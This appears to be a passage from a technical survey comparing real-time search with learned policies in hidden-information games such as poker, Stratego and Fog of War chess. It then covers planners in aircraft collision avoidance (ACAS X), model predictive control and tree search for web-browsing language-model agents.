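Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, followed a blueprint early in each hand. When the hand reached a subgame, it searched for a more detailed strategy in real time, taking account of the rest of the game as safe methods require. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it beat four top specialists in this form of poker over 120,000 hands in January 2017. It won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, a smaller margin than DeepStack's, but it faced stronger specialists over a much longer match.

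Libratus also beat Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 computer poker competition, by 63 thousandths per hand, with a margin of error of 28, according to Neuroscience News' *Inner Workings of Poker Champ AI Revealed*. The same two researchers had developed both programs, but Libratus also had a component that used opponents' bet sizes to find and fill gaps in its blueprint, so the result doesn't measure what search alone contributed.

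Earlier experiments tested search more directly by adding real-time endgame solving to a poker program. This significantly improved its results against the strongest competitors of 2013, even though the method was unsafe in general. Unsafe solving can still work well in practice if the beliefs derived from the blueprint are roughly right, and *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving* also found that it sometimes produces strategies that are hard to exploit.

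## Matches in larger games with hidden information

Poker programs can solve subgames during play partly because a Texas hold'em player has only 1,326 possible hands. Between 2019 and 2022, programs reached a high level in StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Stratego, which hide far more information. These programs chose their moves without searching, which seemed to support Millidge's view that direct planning struggles when the state is hidden. But search later succeeded in games of this kind, with Obscuro in a chess variant in 2024 and Ataraxos in Stratego in 2025.

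### Strong play without search

AlphaStar's policy network takes in everything the program has observed since the start of a StarCraft II game and outputs an action. Vinyals and colleagues first trained it to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in a league of almost 900 saved players, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the others. They used a league because plain self-play can cycle between strategies, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

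In 2019 AlphaStar played on the game's official server and reached Grandmaster level with all three races, the sets of units a player can choose from. DeepMind (2019) reported that it ranked above 99.8 percent of active players, which left roughly 180 of the 90,000 ranked European players above it. A version trained only to imitate humans ranked above 84 percent. The final version played only 30 games with each race, and its opponents didn't know they were playing AlphaStar. Vinyals and his co-authors note that the test therefore doesn't directly measure how AlphaStar would cope with someone who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

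AlphaStar's developers write that learning without a model "sidesteps the difficulties of search-based methods due to imperfect models". To search, AlphaStar would have had to use what it could see to predict the course of the game, including what unseen enemy units were doing. It would also have had little time, because it acted about every 370 milliseconds on average. In the later AlphaStar Unplugged experiments, however, search added 153 Elo to a policy trained only on recorded games.

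*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. It played a match against the professional team OG and games with the public. According to Vinyals and colleagues, it beat a professional team and 99.4 percent of online players, but under easier conditions than AlphaStar's. OpenAI simplified some rules, restricted the choice of characters, hand-coded parts of the program's behaviour and let it observe the game without a camera view.

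According to Zhang and Sandholm, AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and the Stratego program DeepNash all lacked search because methods for solving subgames did not scale to games with more hidden information than poker.

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks on a board and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece meets an enemy piece. Each player can arrange the pieces in about $1.4 \times 10^{33}$ ways. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give $10^{66}$ for each player, which appears to be the total for both players together. They left search out of their Stratego program, DeepNash, because a search would have to estimate the opponent's private information, which had too many possibilities for any existing technique.

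DeepNash instead learns an approximate equilibrium through self-play. If a player chooses action $a$ and the opponent chooses $a'$, training replaces the reward $r$ with

$$r - \eta \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \eta \ln\frac{\pi'(a')}{\pi'_{\text{ref}}(a')},$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the two players' policies, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi'_{\text{ref}}$ are reference policies, and $\eta$ is a constant. With $\eta$ at 0.2, a player who chooses an action twice as often as the reference policy does loses 0.14 points each time. This penalty makes self-play settle down instead of going round in circles. The policy it settles on becomes the next reference, and the process repeats. For simple games in which both players choose one action simultaneously, earlier work had proved that these policies converge to an equilibrium.

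DeepNash keeps no explicit belief about the opponent's pieces, but its value estimate still reflects what each player knows. In one game, which it went on to win, DeepNash estimated its chance of winning at about 70 percent even though it had lost two more strong pieces than its opponent. The opponent had revealed most of their strongest pieces, while DeepNash had revealed none of its own.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and took third place in both the 2022 and the all-time rankings. This test was weaker than it sounds, according to Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Most of the strong players had left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. In demonstration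 games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won.

### Common knowledge in Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. A player wins by capturing the opponent's king, and players get no warning when they are in check. Careful lookahead matters as much as in ordinary chess, but a player has to look ahead from many possible positions instead of one known position.

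Zhang and Sandholm use an extreme case to show how many positions can fit what a player has seen. Both players advance all their pawns until each opposing pair stands face to face in the middle of the board, then move their other pieces around behind them. Each side can arrange those pieces in about $2 \times 10^9$ ways without the other seeing any difference, so an information set can have more than a billion members. The common-knowledge set has to allow for both players' arrangements, so it can have about $4 \times 10^{18}$. In practice, players work hard to find out where the enemy pieces are, and over 1,000 games an average of 17,264 positions fitted what Obscuro had seen.

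The common-knowledge set is hard to handle even when the information sets are small. Suppose White can't tell position 1 from position 2. To predict Black's move in position 2, White has to consider that Black may be unable to tell it from position 3. In position 3, White might consider position 4 possible, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm found two positions, each reached after two moves by both players, that look completely different but are connected by a chain of nine such steps. A poker-style solver would have to include the whole chain before it could start solving.

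### How Obscuro searches

Obscuro cuts the chain short. For each move, it works as follows:

1. List every position that fits the observations so far, usually at most a million, and draw a few hundred at random.
2. Combine these positions with the relevant part of the tree from the previous move to form a smaller game.
3. Compute an approximate equilibrium of this game with a fast variant of CFR, the method poker programs use.
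4. Add new positions to the tree where the current strategies suggest they matter.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until time runs out, then choose a move.

In step 2, Obscuro keeps only the positions consistent with its own observations and those that, as far as it can infer, the opponent might consider possible. Its observations rule out some of these positions, but it still computes what it would do in them because the opponent's best reply depends on it. This allows Obscuro to bluff. In one game, playing White, it captured with its bishop on a square that Black's queen defended. Black couldn't see whether White's queen protected the bishop, so recapturing would have risked Black's queen.

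Dropping the remote positions can lead to mistakes. Zhang and Sandholm give an example in which an earlier version of the method makes a strategy worse, so there is no guarantee like the one safe subgame solving gives in poker. They argue that the method usually works in practice and that computing a complete solution is infeasible.

In step 4, the players take turns to explore. The exploring player tries a wider range of moves, while the other follows its current strategy. The search doesn't expand positions that neither player would choose to reach, because they can't affect the equilibrium. With five seconds per move, the tree grows to about a million positions and an average depth of 10.7 plies.

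At the end of each line it searches, Obscuro evaluates the position with Stockfish 14, as if both players could see the whole board. DeepStack's value estimates for poker depended on every hand each player might hold, but Obscuro uses a single number per position, so hidden information affects its decisions only within the search tree. This approximation is cruder than DeepStack's, but it let Zhang and Sandholm use a strong chess network without training their own.

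### What Obscuro's results measure

Obscuro played 20 games against the top-ranked human in August 2024, with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. It won 16 and lost 4, running on an ordinary desktop computer. It also scored 85.1 percent in 1,000 games against the best earlier program, which Zhang and Sandholm had also written.

With only 20 games, the result against the human is consistent with a true score between about 56 and 94 percent. Luck also plays a large part. After White's first move c4 and Black's reply d5, White's queen can move to a4 and attack the king from a square Black can't see. Black would lose a pawn by always guarding against this, so Obscuro sometimes takes the risk and can lose on the next move. A player who never took such risks would be predictable, and an opponent who could predict every move would know the whole position, as in ordinary chess.

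Zhang and Sandholm also tested Obscuro against versions of itself with one feature changed, at five seconds per move.

| Change in the opposing version | Obscuro's score |
|---|---|
| Simple formula instead of Stockfish's value estimate | 81.9% |
| No limit on randomising between moves | 70.2% |
| No new planning for its own moves in positions it has ruled out | 58.0% |
| Both players explore at once when the tree grows | 53.3% |
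| Equal weight for all the opponent's possible situations | 53.3% |

The value estimate mattered most. Still, the version with the simple formula, which counts only material and visible squares, scored 55.0 percent against the earlier program because its better search more than made up for its much worse evaluation.

The result for randomising is more surprising, since good play requires unpredictability. Obscuro normally plays its most probable move. It randomises only when its solution looks safe, and then among at most three moves. An unfinished solution keeps fluctuating, so some moves have a positive probability only by accident. Removing them evidently improves play more than the loss of unpredictability harms it.

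More time helps, but each doubling helps less than the one before. In the table, each version plays one with half as much time, over 10,000 games.

| Time per move | Score with more time | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 to 1/8 second | 56.4% | 45 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 second | 56.7% | 47 |
| 1 to 2 seconds | 53.7% | 26 |
| 8 to 16 seconds | 52.3% | 16 |

Together, the eight doublings add about 240 Elo for 256 times as much search. None of the tests removes search altogether, so they don't show how well a policy network would play Fog of War chess on its own.

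### A belief network for Stratego

Obscuro starts by listing every possible position, which no computer could do for Stratego's $10^{33}$ arrangements. Sokota and his co-authors' program, Ataraxos, instead uses a neural network to generate plausible arrangements. They trained this belief network on games Ataraxos had played against itself, where the true rank of every piece is on record. The network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time, basing each prediction on what the player has seen and the pieces it has already predicted.

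Ataraxos also has a move network that gives move probabilities and a value estimate. It learned from self-play, with a penalty for straying from random play that Sokota and colleagues gradually relaxed. When Ataraxos has to move, it does the following:

1. Draw a set of possible arrangements from the belief network.
2. For every legal move and every arrangement, play the move and continue for 39 more plies, with the move network choosing for both sides. This takes about 1,000 rollouts in total.
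3. Average the value estimates of the final positions for each legal move $m$ to get $\hat{q}(m)$.
4. Adjust the move network's probabilities once and pick a move at random from the result.

The new probability of a move is proportional to

$$\Big(e^{\hat{q}(m)}\,\rho(m)^{\alpha}\,\pi(m)^{\beta}\Big)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)},$$

where $\pi$ is the move network's policy and $\rho$ is a policy that picks a piece and a move for it at random. The constants $\alpha = 0.002$ and $\beta = 0.02$ set how strongly the result stays tied to each of them.

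Suppose there are two legal moves, equally likely under $\rho$, and the network assigns them probabilities of 70 and 30 percent. Values run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If the second move's estimated value from the rollouts is 0.01 higher than the first's, its probability rises from 30 to 42 percent. If the difference is 0.05, it rises to 82 percent.

This is the same kind of update that Ataraxos makes in training, applied to a single decision. It estimates the value of each move by assuming that both players have followed the learned policy so far and will continue to, without computing an equilibrium or using common-knowledge sets. The opponent may have played differently, which is the danger of unsafe solving in poker. Keeping the new policy close to the learned one limits the harm if the assumption is wrong.

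The table compares versions of the search. The uncertainty for the versions with search is between about 16 and 48 Elo.

| Version | Seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Move network alone | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| Full search: 1,000 rollouts of 40 plies | 1.26 | 2,218 |
| 1,000 rollouts of 10 plies | 0.46 | 2,189 |
| 200 rollouts of 10 plies | 0.26 | 2,169 |
| Full search, with beliefs that assume random play | 1.07 | 2,148 |
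| Full search, with no tie to the learned policy | 1.26 | 1,733 |

Full search adds 123 Elo, which corresponds to an expected score of 67 percent against the network alone. The lightest search in the table adds 74 Elo. A search that infers the hidden pieces as if the opponent had moved at random also beats the network alone, but by a smaller margin.

Without the tie to the learned policy ($\beta = 0$), the program is 362 points worse with search than without it. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploits quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share. The formula also becomes so sensitive that, in the example with two moves, an advantage of 0.01 would raise the second move's probability from 30 to 99 percent. With 25 legal moves, each average comes from only 40 rollouts, so a difference that small could easily be chance. Search in StarCraft II and Sokoban similarly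 picked actions whose estimated values were too high.

### The matches against Niemeijer

In 2025 the Stratego program Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games and earned an extra $100 for each win. These conditions made the match a much harder test for exploitable weaknesses than AlphaStar's or DeepNash's online games. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship.

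Search may not explain all of the difference between DeepNash and Ataraxos, because Ataraxos also learned far more efficiently. It trained on about a thirtieth as many games, and Sokota and colleagues put its training cost at less than 8,000 dollars, compared with at least 3 million for DeepNash. They proposed a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

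Counting draws as half a win, Ataraxos scored 85 percent against Niemeijer, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo. If search accounts for 123 of those points, the move network alone would have scored about 74 percent. This estimate is rough because Elo differences in Stratego don't carry over reliably from one opponent to another. Still, better learning appears to account for more of Ataraxos's lead than search does.

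Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces per side, allows a more direct comparison of play with and without search. The belief network wasn't ready when the matches began, so the policy network first played without search, in 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. It won all three series, including one against Niemeijer, who was ranked first, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. Niemeijer then played another 50 games against the version with search, which won 31, lost 14 and drew 5.

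The program's score rose from 55 to 67 percent, even though Niemeijer had by then learned a good deal about its style. But chance alone could produce a 12-point difference between two series of this length. The Barrage matches are clearer evidence that a learned policy can beat the best humans without search than of how much search adds.

### Hanabi and dou dizhu

Sokota and colleagues applied the same method to two card games and played enough games to measure the effect of search precisely. In Hanabi, players work together to lay down five coloured sequences of cards, for a maximum of 25 points. They see everyone's cards but their own and can give each other only limited hints. A five-player game has more than $5 \times 10^{27}$ possible deals.

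| Players | Average score, no search | Average score, all search | Perfect games, no search | Perfect games, all search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.45 | 24.65 | 70% | 78% |
| 3 | 24.61 | 24.86 | 78% | 90% |
| 4 | 24.47 | 24.85 | 69% | 88% |
| 5 | 23.49 | 24.41 | 27% | 58% |

Each figure comes from 10,000 games. The average score rose with every additional player who searched. Search could have lowered it, because a hint works only if the other players interpret it as intended, and a player who searches may depart from the policy they expect. The score probably rose anyway because the update keeps each searching player close to the shared policy.

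In dou dizhu, a Chinese card game, one player, the landlord, plays against two peasants, and the first player to run out of cards wins for their side. The game has more than $3 \times 10^{24}$ possible deals. A move can combine many cards, so Ataraxos builds each move in small steps and searches at every step. The scores below are averages over both roles, and a positive score means that the program in that row won overall.

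| Program | Against PerfectDou | Against DouZero |
|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos's policy network alone | 0.152 | 0.286 |
| Ataraxos with search | 0.199 | 0.350 |

Without search, the policy network beat both PerfectDou and DouZero, the strongest earlier programs. In a direct match, the version with search beat the network alone by 0.107, about nine times the standard error. Sokota and colleagues suggest that search is especially useful for coordinating the two peasants. The evidence for this is weak, because search improved the peasants' results against the network alone by 0.12 and the landlord's by 0.10, each with a standard error of almost 0.04.

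These comparisons are stronger evidence about search than any of the matches against humans, because they span thousands of games and change only whether the program searches. They also cover both cooperation and competition, so the benefit doesn't depend on a peculiarity of Stratego. As in chess, though, the version with search uses far more computation at each decision.

### A learned policy in Generals.io

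A policy network alone can still be enough to beat everyone. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained one for an online strategy game in which two players expand territory across a grid and try to capture each other's base, the general. Players see only their own squares and the squares next to them. Both players move simultaneously every half second. A public scoreboard shows how much land and how many troops each player has, but not where the land and troops are.

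The network learned by playing against its current self, with no human examples and no reward except for winning or losing. Training took seven days on four graphics processors. During games, the program ran on a laptop and did no search. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test and won 82.5 percent of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

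It also won all 13 rated games against Human.exe, the strongest non-learning program for the game. Human.exe tries about thirty kinds of plan in a fixed order and tracks where hidden armies might be. A learned policy therefore beat a hand-written planner, but Human.exe has no learned policy or value estimate, unlike the planners that have succeeded elsewhere.

Straka and colleagues found signs that the network keeps something like a belief about where the enemy general is. They divided the board into 64 patches and looked at where one part of the network concentrated its attention. After the first contact with the enemy, but before the enemy general was visible, the peak fell on the general's patch 32 percent of the time and within one patch of it 79 percent of the time. Random guessing would achieve 1.6 and 12 percent. Straka and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the network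 uses the information to choose its moves. If it does, the network has learned to compute in a single pass part of what a belief planner computes during play.

They didn't test the program with search, so nobody knows whether search would make it stronger. The half-second turns leave little time for search, but it may be enough. In Stratego, the lightest search in the table took 0.26 seconds per move, although on a data-centre processor instead of a laptop.

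### What a match can isolate

Obscuro and the Generals.io program both beat the best humans at their games. Obscuro searched with a borrowed value estimate, while the Generals.io program used a learned policy alone. These results do not show how much a learned policy would have helped Obscuro, or how much search would have helped the Generals.io program. Likewise, the success of AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and DeepNash without search did not show that search would fail in their games. Their developers judged it impractical or left it out, and in Stratego a cheap method later showed that search was practical.

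Beating the best human means more in some games than in others. Chess has had professionals for generations, while Fog of War chess had about 19,000 active players on its main website in 2025 and Generals.io has several thousand. The best player in a small group that has had less time to explore the game may be easier for a program to beat. "Superhuman" therefore isn't a fixed standard for fairly comparing planning across domains.

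A match against a human is also weak evidence of how a program performs in the worst case. Nobody in these matches trained an attacker against a frozen copy of the program, as researchers did with KataGo. The nearest equivalent is Niemeijer's three weeks of preparation, which produced one win.

All six programs practised on or searched with the actual game or an exact copy of it. Sokota and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to problems that can be simulated quickly and accurately.

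## Planners in use outside games

Outside games, a planner rarely has an exact simulator of the world. In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, pilots may respond late or not at all, the other aircraft may change course, and the sensors are imprecise. The standard sensor's bearing error has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, which corresponds to a sideways error of more than 5,000 feet at a distance of 30,000 feet.

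Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines, assumes that the pilots will respond after five seconds, and applies a large set of hand-written rules. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of 8 if one aircraft has it and 62 if both do. They also describe its successor, ACAS X, whose designers replaced most of the rules with the solution of an MDP.

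### The ACAS X table

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes a prototype developed at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The prototype's basic version represents an encounter with five variables, each limited to a grid of values.

| Variable | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to the aircraft | 21 |
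| Aircraft's own vertical speed | 21 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | 21 |
| Seconds until the two are closest horizontally | 41 |
| Current advice and the pilot's response to it | 23 |

Multiplying these gives about 8.7 million states. A near collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a penalty of 1. The penalty is 0.01 for a first alert or for reversing the advice, and 0.009 for strengthening it. An alert is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than about one percentage point.

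Dynamic programming starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards one second at a time, storing the expected cost of every possible piece of advice in every state. The computation took less than a minute on one processor core and produced a 263-megabyte table. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a later version that took ten minutes, and notes that the possible trajectories outnumber the particles in the universe. The computation is still feasible because trajectories that reach the same state share one entry in the table.

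During the flight, the program updates its belief about the current state once a second, averages the stored costs over that belief and chooses the advice with the lowest average. The prototype did this in less than a millisecond. In one simulated encounter with perfect sensors, descending had an expected cost of 0.012, waiting 0.013 and climbing 0.020, so the program's advice was to descend.

ACAS X is therefore not a direct planner in the sense used here. It uses amortised planning, with a table instead of a neural network. Its designers finish the planning before take-off, and in flight the aircraft only updates its belief state and looks up costs in the table.

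### Simplifying the POMDP

The full problem is a POMDP with several aircraft, and the designers simplified it in five main ways.

- **Horizontal motion.** The basic system for airliners advises only climbs and descents, so it cannot change where the aircraft are horizontally. A separate calculation predicts when they will be closest, and the table reduces all horizontal motion to that one number.
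- **Future uncertainty.** Averaging the table's costs over the belief is the QMDP shortcut, which ignores any uncertainty about the state after the next step.
- **Intruder's altitude.** The prototype used a single best estimate of the intruder's altitude and vertical speed to save time, but kept full distributions for its horizontal position and the pilot's response.
- **Coordination.** When both aircraft carry the system, optimal coordination is a planning problem for two agents with separate observations, which is infeasible to solve exactly. Instead, one aircraft chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb".
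- **Several intruders.** The program looks up the costs for each intruder separately. It then chooses the advice whose worst result across the intruders is least bad.

QMDP gives no value to gathering information, but Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected it to work here because climbing or descending hardly changes what the sensors reveal. The program can still wait for information that will arrive anyway. If the intruder is at nearly the same altitude, the program, unlike TCAS, often delays the alert until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher.

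The program also cannot observe the pilot's response directly, so it infers from the aircraft's vertical speed whether the pilot is following the advice. In one version of the model, a pilot who has not yet responded to a first alert has a 1/6 chance of starting to respond each second. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller instead of TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by recognising that this crew was not complying and reversing its advice to the other crew.

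### Simulated results against TCAS

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested the prototype on simulated encounters based on recorded radar data.

| System | Sensors | Near collisions per million encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Realistic | 143 | 50% |
| Prototype | Realistic | 70 | 20% |
| TCAS | Perfect | 154 | 47% |
| Prototype | Perfect | 61 | 12% |

The prototype halved the number of near collisions and alerted less than half as often. Sensor noise affected the prototype mainly by raising the share of encounters with an alert from 12 to 20 percent. The test doesn't show how many of these extra alerts a planner searching over beliefs could have avoided.

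An earlier test shows how much a planner benefits from an accurate simulator. When the encounters followed the same model of aircraft motion that the designers had used to compute the table, the prototype had 3 near collisions per million encounters and TCAS had 169, more than 50 times as many. In the radar-based encounters with perfect sensors, TCAS had about two and a half times as many as the prototype. The two sets of encounters also differ in other ways, so the mismatch between model and reality may not explain the whole drop in the prototype's advantage.

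By 2012, after several rounds of tuning, ACAS X had 47 percent less collision risk than TCAS in simulation and 40 percent fewer alerts. But the improvement depended on the situation. The table shows the number of alerts during normal, safe procedures.

| Procedure | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Level flight, 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Level flight or levelling off, 1,000 feet apart | 2,023 | 444 |
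| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

The aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X did worse on parallel approaches because its designers had not included them in the model. In a model without runways, an aircraft lining up with the adjacent runway looks much like one on a collision course.

All these comparisons are with hand-written rules, so they are good evidence that optimising against a probabilistic model can beat such rules, but they don't show whether planning beats a learned policy. Katz and colleagues say that others have tried deep reinforcement learning on the problem, and call these techniques often brittle and in need of careful tuning.

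The designers also spent 15 months alternately simulating the system and adjusting it, partly by hand. Test pilots flew 279 scripted encounters, and nine months of ordinary flights led to further changes. The American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists the airliner version, like TCAS, as meeting Europe's requirement to carry a collision avoidance system.

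Some fixed rules still override the table. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided at low altitude over the Potomac in Washington. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports a simulation in which a prototype of ACAS X for helicopters warned the helicopter's crew of nearby traffic 73 seconds before the collision. But neither TCAS nor the airliner version of ACAS X would have told the airliner's pilots to climb or descend, because both suppress such advice near the ground.

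### Belief search on the same problem

Two years before the prototype, Wolf tried direct planning at the same laboratory in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Using Monte Carlo Real-Time Belief Space Search* (2009). The program represented the belief by particles and searched a tree of actions and observations during the flight. Each step had 18 branches, from six possible vertical speeds with three sampled observations each, so a tree three steps deep had up to 6,175 nodes. Wolf tested the program on 76 simulated encounters in which the aircraft passed close to each other.

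| System | Near collisions | Average deviation from the planned path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 0 feet |
| TCAS | 1 | 108 feet |
| Belief search, 10 particles | 31 | 49 feet |
| Belief search, 100 particles | 29 | 50 feet |
| Belief search, 1,000 particles | 28 | 52 feet |

The search prevented only a few of the near collisions. Wolf's explanation is that near collisions are rare among the sampled futures, so a small sample often contains none. Raising the penalty for a near collision helped only up to a point, since the penalty has no effect on a plan if none of the sampled futures includes one. Dynamic programming avoids this problem because it weights the modelled outcomes by their probabilities, however small, rather than relying on a sample.

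This early program had severe limitations. It could change its advice only every five seconds, while TCAS can every second, and it ran in slow software. Wolf left out 24 encounters that each took more than an hour to compute. POMCP and DESPOT, the planners that later made belief search much more efficient, did not yet exist. The experiment therefore shows that one belief planner failed with the computing it had, which doesn't rule out belief search in this domain. Wolf proposed several remedies, including sampling more of the futures that end in a near collision and using QMDP, which the prototype later adopted.

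The choice of problem also contributed a lot to the table's success. Advice has to be simple enough for a pilot to follow under stress, so there are only a few actions. Encounters last less than a minute, which limits the horizon, and most involve just one intruder. These features suit almost any planning method. We therefore can't tell from ACAS X whether planning would have worked on a harder version of the problem, or which simplification mattered most.

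### When the table no longer fits

A version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, comes closer to such a test because it also advises turns. The table for turns needs seven variables instead of five, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026). If each extra variable had only 20 values, the table would have 400 times as many states.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) gives the size of the full table as hundreds of gigabytes. The table's designers kept only one entry in 180, but that still left more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft electronics. The paper's solution is a neural network trained to reproduce the table's values. The network is effectively a learned policy, trained entirely on a planner's output.

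Such a network may give different advice from the table in states nobody has checked. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a way to guard against this. Engineers divide the possible states into boxes, and a verification program checks for each box whether the network's possible advice is consistent with the table's. The final system combines the network with parts of the table, so the engineers try to find a network that makes the combination as small as possible.

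### Model predictive control

Robots and cars usually have too many variables for a table of every state, so their controllers often use model predictive control, also called receding-horizon control. The controller estimates the current state, finds the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out the first action, and then repeats the process from a new estimate. TD-MPC2 and the robot-arm planner V-JEPA 2-AC work this way with learned models. Conventional controllers use equations of motion instead and can replan many times a second.

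They can do so because they adjust a single sequence of actions instead of searching a tree. Suppose a car's controller plans three seconds ahead in 60 steps, choosing a steering angle and an acceleration at each. Even with only five options per step, a tree would have $5^{60}$, or about $10^{42}$, sequences. The controller starts from one sequence, such as the remainder of its last plan, and adjusts its 120 numbers. A slightly different steering angle leads to a slightly different path, so the controller can calculate which small changes would improve the plan. This works much less well for choices such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, because no series of small improvements leads from one to the other.

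The method also has a weakness when the future is uncertain. In its basic form, it commits to a single sequence of actions and ignores that later actions could depend on what happens first. Suppose an intruder is equally likely to climb or descend, and its choice will be clear in five seconds. Acting now leaves a 10 percent chance of a near collision. If the aircraft waits, the right manoeuvre will leave a 2 percent chance and the wrong one 60 percent. Because the method fixes the later manoeuvre in advance, it calculates the risk of waiting as 31 percent and acts now, although waiting to see what the intruder does would reduce the risk to 2 percent.

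A planner that has to fix the later manoeuvre in advance rates waiting at (2 + 60) / 2 = 31 percent, so it acts now, while one that accounts for being able to choose later rates waiting at 2 percent and waits. Replanning doesn't correct the first planner's mistake because it has already acted. Katz and colleagues cite a comparison in which planners that fixed their actions in advance did poorly in highly random environments, while dynamic programming did better.

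POMDP planners avoid this mistake, and at least one has run on a real vehicle. DESPOT, which searches a tree built from a limited number of sampled scenarios, controlled a robot golf cart among pedestrians and replanned about three times a second. The hidden part of the state was where each pedestrian intended to go. As in ACAS X, the engineers kept the action set small by giving part of the problem to another method, so DESPOT chose only the cart's speed while a separate program planned its path.

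### Tree search on websites

Language-model agents carry out tasks on websites, such as finding a product or changing a setting in an online shop. *Branch-and-Browse* (2025) describes the basic design as a single loop of reasoning and acting. The model reads the page, writes out its reasoning about what to do next, clicks or types, and reads the result. Any planning takes place in that reasoning, and the agent follows only one course of action on the site.

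*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh and colleagues, 2024) added an explicit search to a language model agent. At each page, the agent considers up to five actions and looks up to five actions ahead, within a search budget of 20. A language model estimates the value of a page by judging, from the task and screenshots of the steps so far, whether the task has succeeded, has failed or is on the way to success. The model needs no extra training for this.

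On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, search raised the success rate of a GPT-4o agent from 15.0 to 19.2 percent. The agent with search was allowed only five actions per task, yet it did substantially better than one without search that was allowed 30. But the limit of five excludes actions tried during search. Five searches with a budget of 20 each could involve up to 100 steps, so the comparison doesn't show that search is a better use of the same amount of computing.

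An agent searching a website also has to return to the earlier page before it can try a second link. If the browser's back button doesn't restore the earlier state, the agent can start over and repeat its actions, but then it has to repeat four actions for each new one it tries from a state four actions deep.

Some actions, such as placing an order or sending a message, can't be undone. This does no harm in WebArena, because its shops and forums are copies that researchers can reset. On a live site, an agent can safely explore product pages, but it has to decide whether to buy without trying the purchase first. It could predict the result with a learned world model, but its search would then rely on a model that may be wrong.

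Later agents limit their search more tightly. *WebOperator* (2025) considers three actions per page, keeps at most four unexplored options open and limits the whole task to 20 steps. It also stores what each page looked like on the first visit, so it can check whether the agent has returned to the same state. Its evaluation covers WebArena and a benchmark based on real websites.

*WebOperator* and *Branch-and-Browse* both compare search methods using versions of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *Branch-and-Browse* treats search as independent of improvements to the model, so an agent could in principle benefit from both. But the combined gain may not equal the sum of the two. A stronger model proposes better first actions, which leaves fewer mistakes for search to correct, and it can compare several plans in its written reasoning before acting on the site. However, it may also judge unfinished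 attempts more accurately, which would make search more reliable. Measuring the net effect would require running a current model with and without search, using the same total computing, on tasks where some actions are irreversible.
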